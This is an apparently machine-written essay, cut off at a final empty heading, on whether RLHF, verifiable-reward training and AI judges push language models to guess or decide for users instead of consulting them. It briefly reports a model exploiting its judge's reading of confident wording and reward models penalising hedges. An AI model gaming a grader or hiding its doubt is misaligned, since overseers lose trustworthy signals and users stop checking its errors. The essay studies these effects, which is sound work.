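# Do AI Alignment and Training Methods Favor Replacing Human Judgment over Augmenting It?

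## What it means to replace or augment human judgment

Automation and augmentation are two ways of dividing work between people and artificial intelligence (AI). In automation, the AI completes a task with little or no human input between the request and the result. In augmentation, the AI improves what a person does or decides while the person keeps making substantive choices. Those choices call for human judgment about what to aim for, which option to take, and whether a result is good enough.

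The distinction now matters in practice for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the same model can either replace a person's judgment or augment it. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that technologists, business executives and policy-makers all have excess incentives to automate. A narrower hypothesis, parts of which may be wrong, is that companies train and test their models in ways that reward finishing a task alone more than helping someone decide.

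### One contract, drafted two ways

Suppose the owner of a small factory needs a supply contract with a new customer. She describes the deal to a chatbot in two sentences and asks for a draft. She does not say what she owes if a shipment arrives late, which country's courts would hear a dispute, or whether either side can end the contract early.

A model that automates the task fills those gaps with the usual terms for such contracts and returns twelve finished pages. A model that augments her judgment might write most of the same text, but it stops at the late-delivery clause to ask whether her business could survive a penalty of ten percent a week. It also drafts two exit clauses, explains whom each one favors, and lets her choose. The final wording could be identical in both cases, but in the second the owner chose the terms and knew there was a choice to make.

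Nothing in this makes augmentation the better service. If she has signed fifty contracts like this one, the questions waste her afternoon.

Offices often fall somewhere between replacing human judgment and augmenting it. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews that Claude's maker, Anthropic, held at 58 American companies, describes law firms where AI writes the first draft and lawyers still judge it. A junior lawyer reviews the draft alongside a senior one, so that the junior still builds up judgment.

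A scale describes cases like this better than a pair of labels. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) propose one with five levels. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. H3 is an equal partnership that outperforms either party alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. They count H1 and H2 as automation and H3 through H5 as augmentation, but they don't consider a higher level inherently better. For example, H1 may suit a routine confidentiality agreement but probably not a contract that stakes the factory on one customer.

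Augmentation also changes how people work less than automation does. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps that different workers took on the same tasks. Workers who used AI to augment their work followed the same steps as unaided workers 76.8% of the time, close to the 84.0% match among unaided workers. When people used AI to automate, the match fell to 40.3%, as they spent their time instructing the AI and then reviewing and debugging its output. The automation figure must come from few people, since only about a quarter of the human workflows involved AI and three quarters of the AI users were augmenting.

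### From Licklider to the present

The idea of augmentation predates computers that could draft a contract. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparatory work such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the answer was obvious. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself, but he built on the finding in his later work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

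Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. The operators who remain in those systems do whatever proved infeasible to automate, and they are "there more to help than to be helped." A system can therefore include a person without augmenting them. Licklider also conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of the functions then considered exclusively human. He saw the partnership as an arrangement for the interim, which he guessed could last 10 years or 500.

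Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, by the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), gave the goal its lasting name. It defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and it included attorneys among the professionals who might benefit. In Engelbart's example, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk." The architect places a building on a hillside, and the clerk redraws the view. When the architect asks about glare, the clerk works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also argued for improving the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods, rather than each part in isolation.

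For both men, the limits of the hardware largely determined the division of labor. A 1962 computer could not have chosen the building's layout. Current models can propose goals, generate hypotheses and criticize drafts, which covers much of what Licklider reserved for people, so somebody now has to decide which work to leave to them. Brynjolfsson restated the choice in economic terms, arguing that AI substitutes for workers and weakens their bargaining power when it replicates what they already do, but complements them and keeps them indispensable when it lets them do new things.

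### How developers make a model

Developers first pretrain a model by training it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it simply continues whatever document it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. When the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was," the pretrained model produces George W. Bush, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Pretraining text presumably includes both finished contracts and lawyers' questions to their clients, and prediction alone does not favor either as a way to treat a user.

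Developers then tune the model on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually begin by training it on sample requests paired with good answers. Next, people compare alternative responses to the same request and mark which they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The main model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model toward responses that score well. As Lambert explains, RLHF works at the level of whole responses and teaches the model what a better response looks like without prescribing the exact words. After such training, a comparable model answers the question about 2006 in two plain sentences. For the factory owner, the result depends heavily on what the raters saw. If one response is a complete contract and the other is a question about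 late deliveries, the raters must judge the question before anyone has answered it, and the effect of their rating on the model depends on the details of the reward formula.

A further stage trains the model on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and an automatic check scores the outcome. This score is called a verifiable reward. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In 2025, Lambert described this as the newest type of tuning and said it boosts performance where such checks exist. No person needs to take part in the rollout. The method is poorly suited to contracts, because no test suite contains the fact that a ten percent penalty would ruin this particular factory.

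Finally, a company places the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions, stopping rules and ways to contact the user. A scaffold can turn a chatbot into an agent, which Shao and colleagues define as a system that performs tasks autonomously on someone's behalf, designing its own workflow and using software tools. The scaffold changes the model's behavior without further training. One scaffold might let the model pause to ask the factory owner a question, while another might include instructions to finish without interrupting her and email the contract to the customer.

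### Whose judgment?

Even with clear definitions, the same use of AI can count as both augmentation and displacement. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, which label applied to an AI model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory said both did, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). The model would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant, an example of what McCrory called the "uneven incidence" of AI's effects. The same overlap appears in the founding text of augmentation, since Licklider had spent some of the hours he hoped to hand to a computer telling an assistant how to plot.

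The effect can also run the other way, when automating one person's skill helps many others. In Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe London taxi drivers, who studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and the drivers' wages fell. The same maps, combined with ride-hailing apps, let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone, though these counts don't measure hours or earnings. In the economists' formal model, the gain depends on many workers lacking the scarce skill. If every worker already has it, automating it can lower wages.

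Something like Furman's puzzle is visible inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now produces more code per person and that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the shift in hiring, but the pattern fits the interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), where companies described few layoffs and reduced hiring. The displaced assistant may be someone who was never hired, and so does not appear in any record of how people use the product.

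Measures of automation can also misrepresent whether people keep their judgment. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports an automation share, the proportion of conversations in which the user delegates instead of collaborating. The category includes a user who asks for edits to an email and then asks for a more casual version. Yet that user is still exercising judgment by assessing each result and asking for changes. Conversely, a person who goes twenty rounds with a chatbot could be counted as collaborating while accepting every suggestion unread.

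Any claim that an AI augments or replaces judgment needs to specify whose judgment and which decision. For training methods, that person is most naturally the user. Training can change whether a model consults a user such as Furman, but Furman decides whether to keep employing an assistant.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI development favors replacement tend to run together three claims, and each could be true without the others.

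One possibility is that the training objective itself penalizes involving a person, so a model that stops to ask about late deliveries gets a lower reward than one that guesses, even when asking would have produced a better contract.

The choice of tasks and tests can also favor replacing human judgment. A reward for good final results may seem neutral, but if every training prompt contains all the facts and nobody is available to answer questions, the model has no chance to learn when asking one helps. Tests built the same way would not show that the model lacks this skill.

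Or customers may simply want to delegate. Anthropic's own figures make this plausible. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation in 77% of transcripts from the programming interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software, and augmentation in 12%. On the Claude chatbot the split was nearly even. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting on a person. A buyer who sees that number will want agents that ask fewer questions. Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in early 2025 and found a positive attitude to automation for 46.1% of tasks, mostly because it would free up time for more valuable work. But in 45.2% of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. The workers who answer such surveys,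 though, are often not the people who buy the software.

The remedy depends on which claim is true. Developers can change the reward if it is the cause, but if customers want to delegate, a model retrained to consult them may just annoy them.

Experiments could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. To test the objective, a developer would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks in the same scaffold, scoring one copy on its first response and the other on the contract the owner finally accepts. If the second copy consults her more, the reward made the difference. To test the choice of tasks, the developer would keep the reward the same and add problems in which the user can supply a missing fact. To test the scaffold, the developer would run the same finished model with and without a means of reaching the user, which requires no training. To test demand,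 the developer would offer customers both ways of working at equal price and quality, assign the default at random, and tell customers which decisions the model made for them. They need to be told because an owner who doesn't know that the model picked her late-delivery penalty hasn't expressed a preference about it.

Each of these experiments should measure the quality of the owner's decisions and the time she spends on them. Counting the model's questions would not be enough, because a model can involve her a great deal by asking ten trivial questions without improving her decision.

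Anthropic's June report comes fairly close to the scaffold comparison. It uses a five-point scale to rate how much Claude decides on its own in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent product for programming, and in ordinary chat combined with Cowork, its agent product for office work. The rating averages 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that gap arises because people delegate more there even when the task is the same. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often run the most capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remains among conversations that use the mid-sized model, Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right, but users chose their product, and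 someone who already wants to hand off a blog post has good reason to open Claude Code. Separating the effect of the software from what its users already wanted would require randomly assigning people to the products.

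## How rewards from human raters treat a question to the user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's opinions of a model's replies, so it is a natural place to check whether training penalizes a model for involving a person. RLHF has no built-in rule about questions to the user. Whether it discourages them depends on what raters see when they choose between two replies, and on how strongly developers then train the model toward those choices.

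### From comparisons to a reward

Call the conversation so far x, and two possible replies A and B. The reward model gives each reply a score, R(x, A) and R(x, B). A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the two scores into the probability that a rater picks A:

P(A beats B) = exp(R(x, A)) / [exp(R(x, A)) + exp(R(x, B))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that raters pick the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Developers use this formula to fit the reward model to the raters' choices, and then train the main model to maximize

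average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where y is the reply, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, training would exploit every quirk of an imperfect reward model.

Under the two formulas together, a mild preference among raters for answers over questions can produce a model that rarely asks questions. In theory, the model that does best on this objective gives each reply its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model asks a question on 20% of vague requests and answers the rest, and raters pick the answer over the question 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. The best model then asks on about 3%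 of those requests if β is 0.5, and about 8% if β is 1. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, and real questions don't all earn the same score.

In the usual setup, y is a single reply and the next request comes from an unrelated conversation, so if the reply is a question, nobody answers it. Neither formula requires this, since y could also stand for a whole conversation. But when y is one reply, raters have to imagine any benefit of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore favor complete but presumptuous answers, and propose basing labels on simulated later turns instead.

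Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, shows how much rating screens vary. For its early Claude models, Anthropic had raters review the full conversation and then compare two replies on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, allows them. ChatGPT has shown its users two replies side by side, and many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These differences matter when a reply asks the user a question, because a user who compares two replies to her own request knows what she meant and how much a wrong interpretation would matter to her, whereas a hired rater has to guess at both.

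In practice, almost everyone reduces each comparison to one chosen and one rejected reply, so the record is the same whether a rater finds the draft slightly better or finds the question useless. Lambert also objects that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. A clarifying question, for example, takes some of the user's time now and may save her more later, but the rater's choice records neither amount.

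### When a question is worth its cost

Go back to the factory owner and her supply contract. Suppose the usual late-delivery clause would suit her with probability p = 0.7, and measure costs on a scale where a contract she is happy with is worth 1. Answering a question costs her c = 0.1 in time and attention. Redoing the work after a wrong guess costs r. If the model asks, she pays c. If it answers first, she pays r only when the guess is wrong, so her expected cost is (1 − p)r. Asking is better when

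c < (1 − p)r

If she is reading the draft in a chat window, she can easily fix a wrong guess. With r = 0.2, answering without asking first has an expected loss of 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 she would lose by being asked, so the model should answer. If an agent will email the contract straight to her customer, r might be 0.8. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.24, so the model should ask. The two options have the same expected loss when r is one third.

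Raters who score only the first reply may see the same twelve finished pages and one-line question in both cases. Neither text includes the value of r. If raters pick the twelve pages both times, their label is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Conscientious raters who worry about late-delivery penalties might make the opposite error and pick the question both times, and a model trained on their choices would interrupt people about clauses they could fix in ten seconds.

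The example assumes that the owner notices a wrong guess. If she doesn't, the clause could cost her far more a year later than a second draft would have. The example also holds p fixed. At p = 0.95, answering first has an expected cost of only 0.04 even when r is 0.8. A better-informed model should therefore ask less, so a falling rate of questions is not by itself proof that training has gone wrong.

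A third option, writing the draft and stating plainly which term was a guess, will often be better than the other two. The owner gets her twelve pages and still knows there is a decision to make. Whether RLHF allows this depends on how raters judge admissions of doubt.

### Questions at the wrong moment

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of preference training on questions most directly, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied three ways people build shared understanding in a conversation: asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4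 then classified the human and machine messages.

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and the model in 10.8%. The supporters asked for clarification in 3.1%, and the model never did. The gap was smaller in the English lessons, where the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers.

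To find out which stage of training was responsible, the team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions of it during each stage. The first stage, training on example conversations, had no detectable effect on whether the model used these acts where humans did. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Agreement with humans fell as this stage went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgments. One possible reason is that questions appeared in only 13.77% of the preferred replies in the training data, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

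An AI system had supplied the preferences in that dataset, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about human raters. But Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, and found the same pattern. Agreement with humans fell by an average of 39.0% after training with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, and by 42.5% after DPO. The frequency of the three acts fell much less, by 7.0% and 12.1%.

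The frequency and timing of questions can even change in opposite directions. In the emotional support conversations, Mistral asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of its messages before preference training and 16.0% after. Its requests for clarification rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but the margins of error are wide enough that there may have been no change. The evidence that preference training worsened the model's timing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suppressed every kind of question.

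Telling a model to ask more questions does not make it ask them when a human would. When the team instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, its follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, and its clarifications matched the human ones slightly worse than chance. Humans don't fully agree about when to ask either. Two counselors who independently wrote the next message scored about 0.36 for agreement on follow-ups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.12 for GPT-3.5 without the added instruction.

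All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Emotional support also calls for more questions than most jobs do. A lawyer drafting routine contracts would ask fewer, which might be appropriate for that work.

### How raters treat doubt

A draft that flags its own guesses is judged by the same comparisons. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why language models so rarely admit to being unsure. They tested an open reward model, trained on human-feedback datasets, with questions about capital cities and replies that consisted of an opening such as "I think it's." Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

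Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the reward model's scores for plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Raters' preferences in the underlying datasets were much weaker. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and hedged text won 9% less often than plain text in direct comparisons. Raters didn't favor emphatic certainty either, since it was also slightly more common in rejected texts. A slight preference against hedging among raters seems to have become a large penalty in the reward model. Part of that penalty may be an artifact of the test, because the replies stopped before giving an answer, and such fragments would be rare in a reward model's training data.

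Raters may also reject hedged answers more often because those answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and emphatically confident ones 53%. Raters who know the facts would therefore reject more hedged answers even if they didn't object to expressions of doubt. The reward model's penalty is harder to explain this way because the replies it scored contained no facts to check.

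A comparison across stages of training also points to RLHF. Models that had not yet gone through it hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while those that had did the reverse. But these were finished models from OpenAI and Meta, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the raters' choices from that of everything else the companies changed.

People use an AI's wording to decide when to think for themselves. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw how an AI's reply began and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. So if training removes a hedge, the user may stop checking without deciding to delegate. If an AI words every clause of a contract with equal confidence, the factory owner has no reason to stop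 at the one about late deliveries.

Early overconfidence also led to worse decisions later. In another version of the game, players got feedback on each decision, and the AI gave one group five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, yet these players decided correctly only 86% of the time. A second group, whose AI had started out underconfident, reached 98%.

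### Training a model to ask, then to stop

Training can also make a model ask too many questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection built Beam, its first model with freely downloadable weights. To teach Beam to collaborate with people, Reflection included tasks in which another model played a user, such as a customer who needs help. The simulated user sometimes left out information at the start, and some tasks required Beam to ask for it. After this training, Beam also asked unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations.

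Reflection responded by adding two automatic graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalized withheld content, including "clarifying instead of answering" and unwarranted refusals. The team weighted each penalty by how often human labelers agreed with the grader, then multiplied the reward by the resulting factors. For example, a factor of 0.6 would reduce a reward of 0.75 to 0.45. (These numbers are invented because Reflection does not publish the factors.) The penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications.

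One reading is that Reflection corrected a real fault, because Beam was asking questions when c exceeded (1 − p)r, and people are right to mark down needless questions. The team checked the penalties against human judgment and did not ban questions outright. It also attached the penalties to the reward for conversation, so the tasks with simulated users could still reward Beam for asking when the user had a missing fact.

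The other reading is that the fix discouraged Beam from consulting people at all. Asking a question could hardly raise Beam's reward for conversation. Reflection cut each conversation to the user's first message, and an AI judge compared Beam's reply with a fixed reply from another model, so nobody was there to answer a question. The judge used nine attributes of quality, including coverage, which means addressing every relevant part of the request in enough depth. A reply that only asks a question does badly on coverage. It might do well on another attribute, understanding the user's intent, but none of the nine concerns whether the user goes on to make a better decision.

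Checking the graders against human labels protects useful questions only if the labelers can recognize them, which is hard when they never learn what the user would have answered. The habit of asking spread from the simulated-user tasks into conversation, so a reluctance to ask that is learned in conversation could spread to those tasks. Reflection gives no separate figure for questions that users needed.

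The first reading better fits the prompts in that part of training, which were general-knowledge and advice questions where a full answer is usually easy to correct. The second reading becomes a concern when the same model drafts a contract or acts on someone's behalf, because r is then much larger.

Beam's training also suggests that the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning matter a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an equation from population genetics in which a behavior spreads or dies out at a rate that depends on how common it already is and how its rewards compare with those of the alternatives. A version of the equation for overall reward predicted the gains in 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. If the same logic holds for questions, a model that almost never asks them will change slowly, even when the reward favors asking. In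 the example conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used, only 11.83% of the samples had a question anywhere in the assistant's replies. Reflection cut off many of its own example conversations at the first follow-up message that a judge found unnecessary.

### Users who approve of losing the decision

Unlike hired raters, users who rate their own conversations know what they meant, but they still may not reward an AI for leaving decisions to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, the AI wrote every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. The user appeared to send the messages as written.

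Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations the team analyzed. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but stayed below 1% in those about software development.

The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that people had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. When it showed that people had taken on false beliefs, ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

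As in the contract example, the complete reply wins approval now, and the harm from a wrong guess comes later. But the method itself produces part of the drop in ratings, because the team used expressions of regret as one of the signs of harm, and people who regret a conversation seldom rate it highly. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them.

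Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model more directly. They generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the AI to take over, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to lead the AI to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The team then selected the reply that scored highest with a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the best reply from larger batches imitates training harder toward the reward. The share of selected replies that take over stayed roughly flat as the batches grew, though it should have risen if the reward model favored such replies.

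That result counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. Replies that asked for the user's consent or pointed users back to their own values were among both the winners and the losers, and the reward model showed no consistent bias against them. The test used artificial prompts and one company's reward model. The AI grader that sorted the replies was also noisy, and sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best." The test is still the closest thing here to a test of how a recent reward model scores replies that hand a decision back to the user. Even a neutral reward, though, would not correct a model that already takes over too readily.

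### Pleasing people and automating their work

Diogo Almeida (2026), in *Jev CEO*, argues almost the reverse of the hypothesis. Almeida worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI. In his account, RLHF trains models for assistance, where part of the task is to satisfy a person who is involved, and its incentives eventually lead to engagement. He defines automation as a process that runs on a server with nobody watching. Automation needs correct decisions and reliable estimates of when the model might be wrong, and human approval guarantees neither. He counts even Claude Code as assistance. He has a commercial interest in the distinction because his company, TypeSafe, has since launched Jev, a model trained by another method and intended for automated decisions.

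Almeida is right that RLHF doesn't aim at dependable automation. A model can be good at satisfying raters and still be unfit to work alone. For example, a rater's approval of a persuasive contract doesn't show that the owner could safely stop reading contracts. Almeida's own example is customer service, where businesses let an AI talk to the customer but keep people in charge of the expensive decisions.

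But an AI can please people while replacing their judgment. The Claude users who asked "what should I do" were heavily involved, some for more than a hundred exchanges, and they tended to approve of the answers even though the AI was making the substantive choices. Almeida's distinction concerns whether a person is present and satisfied, not who decides.

The claim about engagement is weaker. Mistral asked follow-up questions less often after preference training, and Reflection used human labels to help suppress them in Beam. Training for engagement should have the opposite effect, since follow-up questions are an easy way to keep a conversation going. But raters paid to compare replies have no reason to want a longer chat. A company that trained on how long its customers stayed might get a different result.

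Almeida also says that a reward model can easily recognize and penalize visible doubt, which gives the model being trained an incentive to sound sure. The scores that Zhou and colleagues measured support this claim. But this part of his argument also most supports the hypothesis he opposes, because a user who sees no sign of doubt has less reason to step in.

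## Training on automatic checks and AI judges

Human raters can choose a response that asks a question over one that offers a draft, though they seldom do. An automatic check usually gives a question no credit because it tests finished answers. The scale of modern training also makes it hard to involve people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If each had included one question that took a person a minute to answer, Reflection would have needed about 800 person-years of full-time work to answer them all.

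### What a question earns

The usual training method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. The model attempts the same task several times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then compares the attempts with one another. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, the advantage of an attempt is

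A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the factory owner wants a script that lists her late orders, but she doesn't say whether "late" means shipped after the due date or delivered after it. The hidden test uses the delivery date. Of eight rollouts, five guess delivery, two guess shipping, and one stops to ask her. Nobody replies, so that rollout ends without a script and fails the test. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct guess has an advantage of +0.77, while the wrong guesses and the question each get −1.29, so training discourages asking as much as guessing wrong.

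A different mix of right and wrong guesses doesn't help. If all seven guesses are right, the question's advantage drops to −2.65. If all seven are wrong, every rollout scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even though this is when it most needed to ask.

If a simulated user who knows what the owner means is added, the rollout that asks gets a reply, produces the right script and passes. Six of the eight rollouts now succeed, and the advantage for asking becomes +0.58, the same as for a correct guess. The advantage for each wrong guess falls to −1.73. The seven guesses average −0.08, so training now favors asking over guessing, even though the algorithm and the test haven't changed.

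This reward still doesn't account for the owner's time. A needless question would get the same +0.58 as a useful one, as long as the script passed. That may be part of why Beam learned to ask the unnecessary questions that Reflection later penalized.

### Tasks with nothing left to ask

Reflection removed tasks like the late-orders script from most of Beam's training. It started with several million checkable tasks and kept nearly one million, requiring that rewards contain no noise. This requirement excluded tasks with missing instructions or context. For web search, Reflection also dropped questions that a model judged underspecified.

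There is a good reason to remove ambiguous tasks. A lucky guess on one earns as much as skilled work, so the reward is partly random. Asking a question wastes time on every task that remains, so GRPO should discourage it there. But the model then gets no practice at recognizing when it should ask. In this case, the bias toward working alone comes more from the choice of tasks than from GRPO's formula.

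Beam did get some practice with simulated users, whom it could question in 59% of its general tool-use tasks. These exchanges averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. However, Reflection trained two experts from the same starting point, one for reasoning and agent work and one for dealing with people, and used these tasks only in the second expert's reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model to match both experts. On programming tasks, the final model learned only from the first expert, which had not had this practice. The split may matter less than it seems, because habits can carry over from one kind of task to another, as Beam's unnecessary questions did.

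### How fast a habit spreads

The equation that Reflection borrowed from population genetics estimates how quickly a habit such as asking would grow or disappear:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of rollouts that show the behavior, and L is its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)). The selective advantage g is the behavior's average reward minus that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group. The constant κη describes how fast the model learns under the training recipe. A behavior spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was if g is near zero.

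In the late-orders example, π is 1/8. The value of g is −1.48 without a user and +0.66 with a simulated user. Asking would therefore decline more than twice as fast without a user as it would increase with a simulated one.

In the equation, the factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behavior that appears in half of all rollouts but only about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them. At the same g, the rare behavior's log-odds therefore move about 25 times more slowly.

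The test over 318 runs supports this equation only indirectly, because it tested a companion equation, dR/dt = κησ, in which overall reward climbs faster when rewards within a group vary more. Although Reflection fitted the constant on only one run, the predictions reached a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method based only on the model's best score in several tries. Reflection also reports that the equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether various misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards. It used such predictions to suppress rigid templates and unnecessary formatting, which are much easier for a grader to spot than a badly timed question.

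### Half credit for holding back

One part of Beam's training did reward it for not answering. Reflection wrote short factual questions with a single correct answer, and a judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. On average, Beam therefore scores higher by answering than by abstaining only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

In the late-orders example, the same half credit would raise the question's advantage from −1.29 to −0.44. The advantage would still be negative because five of the seven guesses succeed. If only two had succeeded, it would be +0.44.

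Beam rarely abstained at first, so Reflection first trained it on example answers, about two thirds of which were abstentions. Reflection then selected questions on which Beam's own attempts earned differing rewards. This training made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning for the expert that interacted with people.

The effect was clearest at high reasoning effort. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort, compared with 12% afterward. Its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same, which suggests that it had not simply learned to decline everything. Other parts of the training could have contributed, since this compares the model before and after the whole process. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning itself pushes models to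 answer even when they are likely to be wrong. Reflection used a form of GRPO throughout, and with this reward it trained Beam to decline questions instead of guessing.

The right credit for asking a question depends on the task, and the contract example suggests how to set it. In that example, c was the burden on the owner of answering a question, and r was the burden of redoing the work after a wrong guess. If a wrong guess scores 0 and a right one scores 1, asking should score 1 − c/r. With c = 0.1, asking scores 0.5 if the owner can easily fix the draft (r = 0.2) and 0.875 if an agent emails the contract straight to her customer (r = 0.8). Beam's half credit would therefore suit the draft, but the agent emailing the contract should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure.

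Reflection's reward also affects how Beam expresses doubt. An earlier version of the reward had five levels, with separate scores for hedged answers, but Beam learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. In the final version, a hedged answer counts as an abstention and gets 0.5. A model that is 90% sure therefore scores higher if it drops the hedge, since a plain answer gets 0.9 on average. That makes sense for trivia, but a person deciding whether to sign something might want to know that the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

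### Whether reasoning models ask

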